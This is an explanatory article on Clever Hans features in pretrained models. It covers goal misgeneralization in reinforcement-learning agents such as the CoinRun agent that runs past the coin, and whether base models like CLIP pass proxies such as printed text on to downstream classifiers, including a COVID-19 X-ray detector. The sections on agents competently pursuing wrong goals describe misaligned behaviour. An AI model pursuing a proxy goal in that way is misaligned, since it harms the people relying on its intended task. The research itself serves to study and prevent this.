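# Clever Hans features in pretrained representations and the inheritance of misgeneralized goals

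## Clever Hans features, shared representations and wrong goals

A Clever Hans feature is something in a machine-learning model's input that is unrelated to the task but happens to coincide with the right answer in testing. A model that relies on it does well in testing but fails when the coincidence ends. For example, a pneumonia detector may respond to signs of which hospital took the X-ray, and a wolf detector may respond to snow. Developers now build many systems by adapting one large pretrained model, so a Clever Hans feature in the shared model could turn up in every system built from it. Those systems might then all make the same kind of mistake or, in the worst case, pursue the same wrong goal.

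Clever Hans features are named after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, showed around Germany in the early 1900s. He presented Hans as able to add, read and keep the calendar, tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Questioners were unknowingly jerking their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the correct number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement.

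Pfungst then asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and kept still until the horse had reached 14. Hans tapped 14, and 26 trials of this sort gave similar results. The horse had been at a loss when blinders hid the cue, but he followed a cue to the wrong number without trouble.

The head jerk is a proxy, meaning something that coincides with the intended target in training but diverges from it elsewhere. In a crossed test, the proxy and the target point to different actions, as when the questioner asks for 7 but signals at 14. The strength of most of the evidence on machines depends on whether anyone has run such a test. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the machine-learning literature, uses the horse to introduce spurious correlations, such as those between a label and the background or texture of a picture. Researchers call them spurious because they tend to change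 when the data change. Test pictures from the same source as the training pictures will usually contain the same coincidence, so a model can score well on them while relying on the proxy.

### From one base model to many systems

Pretraining means training a model on a large, broad body of data before anyone has decided exactly what it is for. The data is usually unlabeled, and the model learns by predicting some parts of it from others. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which studies what happens when many decision systems share components, uses the standard definition of a foundation model as a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. "Base model" is a more general term for any pretrained model that developers use as a starting point for other systems. Downstream systems are the ones they make from it, such as classifiers, robot policies, reward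 models and chat assistants.

A downstream system mainly gets a representation from its base model. This is the vector of internal activations that the base model computes from an input and that later layers or other models use. An invented example shows how a proxy can be passed on through a representation. Suppose a base model turns every photograph into just two numbers (real ones use hundreds or thousands). The first is +3 if there is snow and −3 if there is none. The second represents the shape of the muzzle, with +1 for a wolf's and −1 for a husky's. A park service wants a wolf detector. In its training photographs, every wolf happens to stand in snow and every husky on grass, so the wolves are represented as (3, 1) and the huskies as (−3, −1).

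The park service chooses fixed-feature transfer, which freezes the base model and trains only a new last layer. This layer has two weights, one for each number. The weighted sum is the score, and a score above zero means wolf. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error) changes them in the ratio 3 to 1, because the two numbers have that ratio in every training photograph. The trained detector classifies all the training photographs correctly. But with weights of 3 and 1, a husky in snow, (3, −1), scores 9 − 1 = 8, so the detector labels it a wolf. A wolf on grass, (−3, 1), scores −8, so the detector labels it a husky.

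The muzzle number alone would have been enough to get every photograph right. Snow counted for more because of the size of the snow number, not because anyone at the park service decided it should. Pretraining had fixed that size before the park service took any photographs.

Full fine-tuning, the other common route, lets all the base model's weights change, so training could in principle shrink the snow number to nothing. But there is little reason to expect that on these photographs, where the snow number never causes an error. Adding some huskies in snow and wolves on grass would make relying on the snow number cause errors, which training could then correct. These photographs would also help with a frozen base, as long as the base model had a muzzle number that the last layer could use instead.

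A second team might build a fox detector on the same base. It would get the same oversized snow number, and yet it would end up with a snow-driven detector only if foxes and snow also coincided in its own photographs. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* has a formula for this double dependence. In that 2024 paper, the harm that a downstream system inherits is

$$CI = g(D_{down},\ f(D_{up}, M, A_{up}),\ A_{down})$$

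where $f$ stands for the model $M$ as it comes out of its pretraining data $D_{up}$ and pretraining method $A_{up}$, and $g$ for the harm that follows once someone adapts it with the data $D_{down}$ and the method $A_{down}$. Since $g$ is left open, the formula predicts nothing by itself. It does make plain that the adapter's own data and method are part of the outcome.

Looser statements of the worry tend to drop that part. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani and colleagues (2021) wrote without qualification that all the adapted models inherit the defects of the foundation model. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) quotes this line as a warning against a field in which everyone follows one recipe. Elsewhere in their report, Bommasani and colleagues more carefully ask for research on how far shared correlations inside foundation models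 might cause uniform failures in the models adapted from them, and they allow that constraints during each adaptation could remove the behaviour. The careful version is better because inheritance should be measured case by case, and the fox detector shows why it might not happen.

### The coin at the end of the level

The errors discussed so far are wrong labels. The clearest examples of a wrong goal come from reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever behaviour brings reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

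In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. The agent's only input was the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so memorising a few routes would not have helped much.

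The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward on every training level, and the agent had learned to reach the end.

The CoinRun agent was trained on the correct reward but scores badly on it in testing. In reward misspecification, by contrast, the designers reward the wrong thing and the system scores well on it. The CoinRun failure is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with a correct signal stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues describe this with two reward functions. The agent trains on a reward $R$, the intended objective, and scores well on it. In the new environment, it scores badly on $R$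 but still acts capably, and it appears to optimize a different reward $R'$.

In capability misgeneralization, a trained system becomes incompetent in new conditions, for example by walking into walls, dying or getting stuck. Test reward is low in both capability and goal misgeneralization, so the definition of goal misgeneralization also needs a measure of whether behaviour is goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues borrow one that compares two probabilities for the path $\tau$ that the system followed. The first, $p_{agt}(\tau)$, is the probability of that path if it came from an agent pursuing a reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The second, $p_{dev}(\tau)$, is its probability if it came from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without an objective, averaged over many such devices. Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and $p_{agt}(\tau)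 > p_{dev}(\tau)$ on average.

Langosco and colleagues tried the measure on scripted paths in a small grid world. Paths that led reliably to where the goal used to be were given a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit one memorised route. The measure separated the two clearly, but the paths were designed for the test, and the researchers say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, the judgement rests on watching the agent play and finding a plausible goal that fits its behaviour.

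In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a partner bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is capability misgeneralization. It showed goal misgeneralization when they swapped the partner for an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert around a map full of obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its past reward. It scored far below a policy of random moves.

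Shah and colleagues, unlike Langosco and colleagues, also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new conditions. "Capable" provisionally means that a little further tuning would get the system to do the task well. If it could not do the task at all, they would call the failure one of capability. Hans does not qualify under this requirement. He followed his cue with great skill, but there is no sign that any amount of training would have enabled him to add 3 and 4.

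The CoinRun agent's behavior fit two possible goals, "go right" and "go to the wall". An agent of this type has an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, with no discernible difference when a coin was in view, which seems to fit "go to the wall". The researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, away from the spot that the critic rated highest.

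The actor and the critic share one image-processing network, yet they ended up with different proxies. This result is limited evidence because it comes from one video game and the two parts learn from different training signals. Still, it is a reason not to infer a shared goal from a shared representation alone.

Which proxy a network learns seems to depend a good deal on which is easier to learn. In a maze game, the same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The training rewards fitted colour and shape equally well, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the training method, much as the preference for snow in the invented example came from the base model.

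### How much variety is enough

The obvious remedy is to move the coin around during training. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some fraction of the levels. Randomizing 2% of the levels was enough to improve the outcome greatly, and randomizing more improved it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied how much of the level the coin could appear in. Scattering the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

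The two groups' results differ slightly on how completely the original agent ignored the coin. Shah and colleagues found that it scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it only got coins by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had a small influence on its behavior.

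Goal misgeneralization was harder to prevent in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and it later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows why an agent can still learn to pursue a proxy goal when a few training levels penalize it. Call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy there can lose a substantial amount of true reward, and let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training. No real training run finds the perfect policy, so suppose that it stops at some policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.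 If the total reward in a level always lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average, because it loses nothing on the ordinary levels. So when $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, that agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and training may stop there. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training method, which the theorem leaves out.

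Their remedy is to change what training optimizes. Regret is the gap between what a policy earns on a level and what the best possible policy would earn there. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels on which the agent's expected regret is largest, and the agent trains to reduce it. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese lies elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels, even if they were rare to begin with. Since the agent can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum worst-case regret therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels from the same space. In the ideal case, that rules out goal misgeneralization. The method doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance, which is useful when the proxy might be hidden in someone else's pretrained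 model.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid-world tasks. In two of them, ordinary training on randomly sampled levels failed until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough. Given this variation, the 2% figure from CoinRun seems specific to CoinRun.

Regret-based methods mostly still worked when distinguishing levels were much rarer. The strongest method, which could edit levels and was given the exact best score for each one, worked at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When it had to estimate regret without those scores, it did worse than ordinary training on one task, in which the agent collects keys to open chests and only chests bring reward. Ordinary training levels have many chests, while the distinguishing levels have many keys, and there the agent may keep collecting keys it cannot use.

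Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the developer can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward on those levels is correct. Both assumptions may hold with a simulator, but they are harder to justify for a hospital that adapts an image model and has only its own scans. The agents also learned their tasks without a pretrained base, so the results show how a wrong goal can arise and how to train against it, but not whether a model can inherit one from its base model.

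### Whether a classifier can have a goal

Much of the evidence about shared base models concerns classifiers, and a classifier is an odd thing to credit with a goal. Shah and colleagues are willing to do it. Spurious correlations in image classification, they write, can be viewed as goal misgeneralization, and they list four cases from earlier work:

| What the classifier was for | The goal that Shah and colleagues attribute to it |
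|---|---|
| Finding malignant skin lesions | Detect rulers, which made the algorithm more likely to call an image malignant |
| Finding pneumonia in chest X-rays | Detect the hospital, since some hospitals had sicker patients |
| Telling "criminals" from photographs of faces | Detect smiles, which were probably commoner among the non-criminals in the data |
| Telling wolves from huskies | Detect snow, which was in every training picture of a wolf |

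(They do not endorse the research on faces. The wolf classifier was a deliberate set-up by researchers who chose the pictures so that this would happen, and the two-number example above is a tidied version of it.)

Their definition allows for these cases because it does not require the system to contain a goal. A system's behaviour is "consistent with" a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, and the wolf classifier does detect snow well. In all four cases, they credit the system with the same capability, detecting features in images.

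Langosco and colleagues are warier. They accept that the two problems are alike, describing both as competent misgeneralization that works in training conditions and fails outside them. But they say that goal failures and capability failures are hard to distinguish in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, goals correspond roughly to an understanding of the reward, and capabilities to an understanding of how the environment works. The CoinRun agent shows that it understands the environment every time it jumps over an enemy, whatever it is heading for. A classifier only produces one label for each picture, so "it detects snow" and "it is bad at wolves in unusual places" describe the same answers, and it's not clear what further observation would favour one description over the other.

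Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task. This should help here, and in the invented example it does. The base model has a muzzle number, so a few photographs of huskies in snow would quickly turn the detector into a good one, and its failure therefore counts as a failure of goal. If the base model had recorded only snow, the same wrong answers would count as a failure of capability. But a large pretrained model represents so many things that nearly any classifier built on one could meet the requirement. The wide definition is therefore loosest for the systems that matter to the question of inheritance.

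The narrower usage seems more useful. People worry about wrong goals because of what a system might do to reach them, and a classifier does nothing after it gives its label. Its mistakes can be systematic, harmful and shared by every system built on the same base without amounting to a wrong goal. The distinction is less clear when another system tries to maximize the classifier's output.

### Why more capability can make a wrong goal worse

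*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why the distinction is worth keeping, using an example from that middle ground. In the example, a system plans its actions using two learned models. A transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the next state from the last state and the action taken. A reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts how much reward a state will bring. The system uses both models to predict the total reward of various courses of action, then takes the one with the highest total.

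Improving the transition model will probably make the system blunder less in unfamiliar conditions, which helps if the failure was one of capability. If the reward model is systematically biased, however, the same improvement can do harm, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, if a camera drone took its reward from the wolf detector that relies on snow, better maps and steadier flying would bring it more reliably to snowfields with no wolves.

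When a system performs poorly in new conditions, developers often try to improve its general ability to generalize. Ngo and colleagues point out that this may be useless or harmful when the problem is the system's goal. Langosco and colleagues add that an incompetent system risks only accidents, whereas a capable one with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. The agent that followed the anti-expert is a toy example, since it would have scored better if it had been worse at following.

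Ngo and colleagues also come closest in this literature to describing how a flawed representation could lead to a flawed goal. They expect that when a system's goals carry over to new situations, it will be because the system has learned robust high-level representations and its goals are framed in terms of them. Their example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, which suggests that it had learned some representation of obedience that did not depend on the language. If goals are built from such representations, and if most of these representations come from pretraining, a fault in the base model's version of a concept could reappear in the goals of systems built on that model.

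That last step is an inference, and the argument behind it is openly conjectural. They wrote a position paper about future systems, and they call it an open question how far existing models plan towards goals that they represent internally. They also say that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many spurious correlations between rewards and features of the environment, though some might remain. Shah and colleagues describe a partial counterexample. They gave Gopher, a pretrained language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Gopher had a misgeneralized goal by their definition, but the proxy evidently came from the ten examples, so a misgeneralized goal in a pretrained model does not necessarily come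 from pretraining.

### Four conditions

The claim that one flawed representation could give many systems the same wrong goal combines four separate claims, all of which must be true.

1. **The proxy is in the base model.** Someone has to find it there, either in the model's internal activations or in its behaviour before adaptation. It is not enough that an adapted system relies on the proxy, since the adapter's data could have introduced it, as the ten worked examples did with Gopher.

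2. **Adaptation keeps it.** Fixed-feature transfer leaves the representation as it was, though the new last layer may give the proxy little weight. Full fine-tuning may overwrite the proxy or leave it alone, depending on whether the new training data ever penalize it.

3. **The adapted system competently pursues it.** This calls for a crossed test, together with evidence that the system's abilities have survived the change of conditions. Hans at a loss behind his blinders would not meet it. The CoinRun agent does.

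4. **Several systems from the same base do so.** They must pursue the same proxy, and the shared base must be the reason.

The last clause of the fourth condition is easy to neglect. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents misgeneralized in the same way across several training runs with different random starting points. These agents had no pretrained base in common, and using the same training levels and the same kind of network was apparently enough to give them the same wrong goal. *Picking on the Same Person* studies automated decisions about people, and there too, sharing training data by itself appeared to make systems more likely to fail the same people. Attributing a shared failure to a base model therefore calls for a comparison with systems trained on the same downstream data but built on a different base.

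The same four conditions apply to every case below, from a chest X-ray classifier built on a general-purpose image model to robot policies that follow a visual cue instead of their instructions. Whether a classifier can meet the third condition depends on the disputed meaning of "goal". It can under Shah and colleagues' definition but not under the narrower usage, however many systems share the error. For a system that acts over many steps, a crossed test can show whether it meets the condition.

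## CLIP's reliance on text and the chest X-ray classifier built on it

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, responds strongly to words printed in pictures. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) traced this trait into PubMedCLIP, a medical adaptation of CLIP, and then into a classifier adapted from PubMedCLIP that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). The figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

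### From CLIP to PubMedCLIP

CLIP has two encoders, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that went with them. At each step the encoders receive a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions, and training pushes each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from the others. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for picture $i$ is

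$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/t}}$$

where $t$ is a scaling constant. The loss is small when the right caption stands out from the rest, whatever made it stand out. If the caption of a street scene repeats the name on a shop sign, reading the sign is enough.

Eslami, de Melo and Meinel (2021), in *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain*, made PubMedCLIP by training CLIP further on ROCO, a set of more than 80,000 medical images with captions from PubMed articles. ROCO includes X-rays, ultrasound, MRI and mammography, and covers the body from jaw to foot, although the preprint at one point describes PubMedCLIP's training data as a very large collection of X-ray scans. They kept CLIP's method of matching images to captions, so nothing obvious in the new training would have stopped the model from using text in the images. They built the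 encoder for systems that answer questions about medical images, and released it in the hope that others would try it on further tasks, such as diagnosis.

### The COVID-19 classifier

To simulate the first months of the pandemic, when X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, Kauffmann and colleagues combined images from two sources. The images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) came from a single hospital and were all negative for COVID-19, because they were taken between 1992 and 2015. A GitHub collection of images from many places provided all the positives and a few negatives. No patient appeared in both the training set and the test set.

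| | COVID-positive (GitHub) | Negative (NIH) | Negative (GitHub) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 272 | 2,552 | 168 |
| Test images | 70 | 45 | 25 |

An image's source was therefore an excellent proxy for the diagnosis. Labelling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would have been correct for 2,824 of the 2,992 training images.

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in PubMedCLIP's representation. PubMedCLIP stayed frozen, a setup called fixed-feature transfer. The classifier's accuracy on the test set was 88.6%, weighting positives and negatives equally. On the GitHub images alone, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier labeled 40% of the negatives as positive.

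The classifier's 40% false positive rate on the 25 GitHub negatives means 10 false alarms. It produced none on the 45 NIH negatives, so its rate across all 70 negatives was 14%. If the test negatives had come from the two sources in the same proportions as the training negatives, the NIH images would have diluted the overall rate further, to about 2.5%.

The sample of 25 images is very small, so each image moves the rate by 4 percentage points, and a standard 95% confidence interval around 10 out of 25 runs from about 23% to 59%. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 10 out of 25 and 0 out of 45. The counts also don't quite match the published figures. An overall accuracy of 88.6% implies 16 errors, six of which must be missed cases of COVID-19, which would put accuracy on the GitHub images at 75.7%.

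The classifier had learned something besides the source. A classifier that used only the source would have scored 82% on this test set and 50% on the GitHub images.

### Splitting a similarity into pairs of regions

The error counts cannot separate the effect of printed text from that of other differences between the two sources, such as the machines or the image quality. To see which parts of the images PubMedCLIP was responding to, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a method from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020). BiLRP takes the similarity of two images, measured as the dot product of their representations (the sum of the products of matching numbers), and divides that score among pairs of regions, one from each image.

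Suppose, as an invented example, that a representation has two numbers and an X-ray has two regions, a printed tag and the lungs. In image A, the tag contributes (3, 0) and the lungs (0, 1), which makes (3, 1). In image B, the tag contributes (2, 0) and the lungs (1, 1), which also makes (3, 1). The similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and it divides as follows:

| | Tag in B | Lungs in B |
|---|---|---|
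| **Tag in A** | 6 | 3 |
| **Lungs in A** | 0 | 1 |

If both patients have COVID-19, a high similarity is correct, but 6 of the 10 points come from matching the two tags and only 1 comes from matching the lungs.

In a real network, the contributions of different regions do not simply add together, so BiLRP works backwards from the representation one layer at a time. At each step, it divides each neuron pair's share of the similarity among pairs in the layer below, according to how much they contributed. Eberle and colleagues proved that the shares sum exactly to the similarity in one common type of network. The proof holds only if the network has no bias terms (constants added at each neuron).

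When Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the strongest links joined text-like annotations in one image to those in the other. PubMedCLIP had placed the images close together because of features unrelated to disease. This fits a two-dimensional plot of its representations, in which the images clustered more by source than by diagnosis.

The classifier's score is itself built from such similarities. For a new image $x$ it can be written as

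$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i) + \theta$$

where $k(x, x_i)$ is the dot-product similarity to training image $x_i$, $\theta$ is a constant, and $\alpha_i$ is positive or zero for COVID-positive training images and negative or zero for the others. So if text drives the similarities, it may also drive the diagnosis. It need not, though. A tag that was equally common among positives and negatives would add to both sides of the sum and largely cancel.

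Kauffmann and colleagues therefore also made heatmaps of the classifier using LRP, the single-image method that BiLRP extends. The classifier took much of its evidence for COVID-19 from annotations on the images, and it also took evidence against COVID-19 from annotations in the upper right corner. Most of the negatives in training came from the NIH, and the annotations on the GitHub negatives did not match those on the NIH images. The researchers think the classifier raised false alarms on the GitHub negatives because this mismatch left it with little evidence for a negative diagnosis.

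CLIP's reliance on text is a good explanation for the classifier's errors, and heatmaps support it as well as the pattern of errors. But a heatmap only attributes a score to pixels. It does not show what the classifier would have predicted without the text. Kauffmann and colleagues did not test this by erasing the annotations, and they did not train the same classifier on a different encoder. In a dataset where an image's source almost determines its label, a classifier built on nearly any encoder might have picked up some sign of the source.

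### Trucks with logos and fish with people

The same study's experiments on ordinary photographs include both of the missing checks. Kauffmann and colleagues took pictures of 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained linear classifiers on four base models. One was CLIP. Two others, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, are trained without captions to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture, such as two different crops. The fourth was a baseline trained on ImageNet's labels.

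BiLRP again showed that CLIP relied on text. CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar largely because of a logo printed in the lower left corner of both, whereas SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the truck itself. Kauffmann and colleagues then inserted a similar logo into all 400 test pictures of trucks. This is a crossed test, because the logo is associated with garbage trucks but most of the pictures show other kinds of truck.

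In the fish task, the suspected proxy was the presence of people. Anglers often pose for photos with a coho or a tench, but not with a lionfish. BiLRP indicated that all three models trained without labels were responding to the people, and CLIP especially to faces. The fish test used only pictures with a person in them and reweighted the classes, so that a person's presence no longer made some kinds of fish more likely than others.

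| Base model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised baseline | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

(The preprint's supplement gives truck accuracies one to three points higher in its text than in its table. The table above uses the tabulated values, which match the main article.)

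Adding the logo lowered the CLIP classifier's score by 4.5 points and the other three classifiers' scores by less than one. With the logo added, 43 of the CLIP classifier's 78 mistakes (55.1%) were other vehicles labeled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% of the mistakes for each of the others. All four classifiers had trained on the same pictures, with the same logo on some of the garbage trucks, so the difference must come from the pretrained models they were built on. Still, the logo can have caused at most 43 errors on the 350 test pictures that showed something other than a garbage truck, so the CLIP classifier used it as one clue among several.

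The fish results are less clear. BarlowTwins fell by 7.5 points on pictures with people, and the supplement puts its accuracy at 81.1% on pictures without them, so the people do seem to have lowered its accuracy. SimCLR scored 78.6% with people and 78.4% without, so its fall from 82.2% can't simply be due to people and may be partly due to how the researchers put the subsets together. SimCLR's errors do fit the researchers' explanation, since more than 70% of the errors made with SimCLR and BarlowTwins were predictions of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised baseline. CLIP lost only 2.7 points, not much more than the baseline's 2.0, although its heatmaps showed that it responded to faces.

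The supervised baseline looks steadiest overall, but it had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet labels, which cover these same kinds of truck and fish. Its results are therefore not good evidence that supervised pretraining is safer for tasks it was not trained on.

### Whether the objective or the data is responsible

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these effects come less from the data than from the training objective and model design. They kept this claim in the journal version, whose abstract calls such biases a primary source of Clever Hans effects. They reason that different base models picked up different proxies, each suited to its model's objective. SimCLR and BarlowTwins can match two cropped copies of a picture using only the person in the middle, who remains in most crops. Printed words and recognisable faces help CLIP find the right caption.

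This is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it, because CLIP differs from SimCLR and BarlowTwins in both its training data and its objective. Of the three, only CLIP used captions in training. Separating the two causes requires varying one while holding the other fixed.

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) examines how text in training pictures affects what CLIP learns. In LAION-2B, a widely used set of about two billion captioned pictures, about 55% of the pictures contained text, and about 15% of all caption words also appeared as text in the picture (30% counting near matches). Lin, He and colleagues trained CLIP models in the usual way on different subsets of 3 million or 12 million picture-caption pairs. The models trained only on pictures containing text were the best at spotting text and the worst at recognising objects, while those trained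 on pictures without text were the best at recognising objects.

They also trained a larger model on 107 million pictures after removing those in which software had detected text. To measure text spotting, they printed single words on a blank background and recorded the model's similarity score for each picture and its word. The filtered model averaged 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. The filtered model is also weaker in general, with 52.6% accuracy on ImageNet against 63.3%, but this does not explain the difference in text spotting, because a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pictures scored 0.268 on text with only 17.6% accuracy on ImageNet.

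With the objective fixed, the data has a large effect on how much CLIP relies on text. The objective surely matters too, because without captions the printed words would have nothing to match. Kauffmann and colleagues have better support for their view in another part of their study, where they compared versions of a simple detector of manufacturing defects that differed only in how they measured the distance between images. All of them did worse after a change in the method of resizing the photographs, but by different amounts. The score that combines missed defects and false alarms fell from 0.93 to 0.74 for one version and from 0.91 to 0.83 for another. Because the detectors had the same data, this difference comes from their design. That result doesn't carry over to CLIP's reliance on text, for which "primary source" seems too strong.

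Lin and colleagues also describe how reliance on text could spread without anyone adapting CLIP. The makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to filter out image-caption pairs that scored below 0.28. Erasing the text from pictures lowered their average CLIP score from 0.336 to 0.297, while erasing patches shaped like the text in other pictures lowered it only to 0.326. The filter therefore favoured pictures whose captions repeated their text. OpenCLIP, a separate model trained on LAION-2B, scored 0.368 on the printed words, higher than CLIP itself. The two models' training sets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but two models with no weights in common may share a proxy because one was used to select the other's training data.

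### Taking the text features out

Kauffmann and colleagues tried to repair CLIP itself, which would spare every developer from fixing the problem separately. In an early layer, they removed the feature maps that responded most to text. A feature map is a grid that records where a learned pattern appears in an image. Removing one map raised accuracy on trucks with the added logo from 80.5% to 83.8%, and removing five raised it to 85.0%. With five removed, accuracy on the original trucks stayed about the same, at 85.2%. Removing 20 was too many, leaving accuracy at 81.2% on both sets.

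Changing only the text features removed nearly all of the loss, which is strong evidence that those features caused the errors. Kauffmann and colleagues did not report the same experiment on PubMedCLIP. The case for inheritance would be much stronger if removing the text maps there also reduced the false alarms on GitHub negatives.

Whether reading text is a fault depends on the task. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another model of images and language, on 3 million pictures either with or without text. Training without text lowered accuracy on questions that require reading from 19.1% to 13.7%, but raised accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures from 68.9% to 71.2%. A system for reading street signs needs the same feature that misleads a truck classifier. Someone auditing a base model before its uses are known will therefore struggle to decide whether to remove that feature.

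### Newer encoders and other medical models

All the base models in the truck and fish tests were ResNet-50s, a convolutional design that predates the transformers now common in vision. CLIP models built on transformers are also sensitive to text. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) examined OpenCLIP transformers of several sizes, up to ViT-bigG. They wrote the name of a wrong object on each picture and trained a linear classifier to recover the written name from the model's final layer. The classifier was more than 99% accurate for every model.

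Hufe and colleagues traced the text's influence to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the picture. Switching off at most about 10% of the heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 22 points in one benchmark and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point. When they increased or decreased how much those heads attended to the picture, the effect of the misleading words rose or fell accordingly. The X-ray study lacks this kind of causal evidence. However, most of Hufe and colleagues' evidence comes from CLIP choosing directly among class names, with no classifier trained on top. They report that their method also helps a medical model that diagnoses skin lesions, so the weakness extends beyond everyday photographs.

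Recent tests on chest X-rays have looked at a different proxy, the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. A visible drain often means that someone has already made the diagnosis. In *Fairness and robustness of CLIP-based models for chest X-rays* (2025), every model tested did worse on images without drains. The models did not necessarily inherit this weakness from CLIP, because a model can also learn the link between drains and pneumothorax from the hospitals' data. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier test of a conventional classifier that had learned directly from labelled NIH X-rays. It scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without, where the score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

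Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on chest X-rays. They froze its ResNet-50 encoder and trained 17 small classifiers on successive layers to detect pneumothorax. The last classifier scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap. Confidence diverged between groups of images in the later layers. They consider this a sign that the model uses drains, because earlier research found that localised proxies emerge in those layers. The evidence is weak because software had labelled the drains in the negative images, and when they checked five images by eye, three labelled as having no drain did have one.

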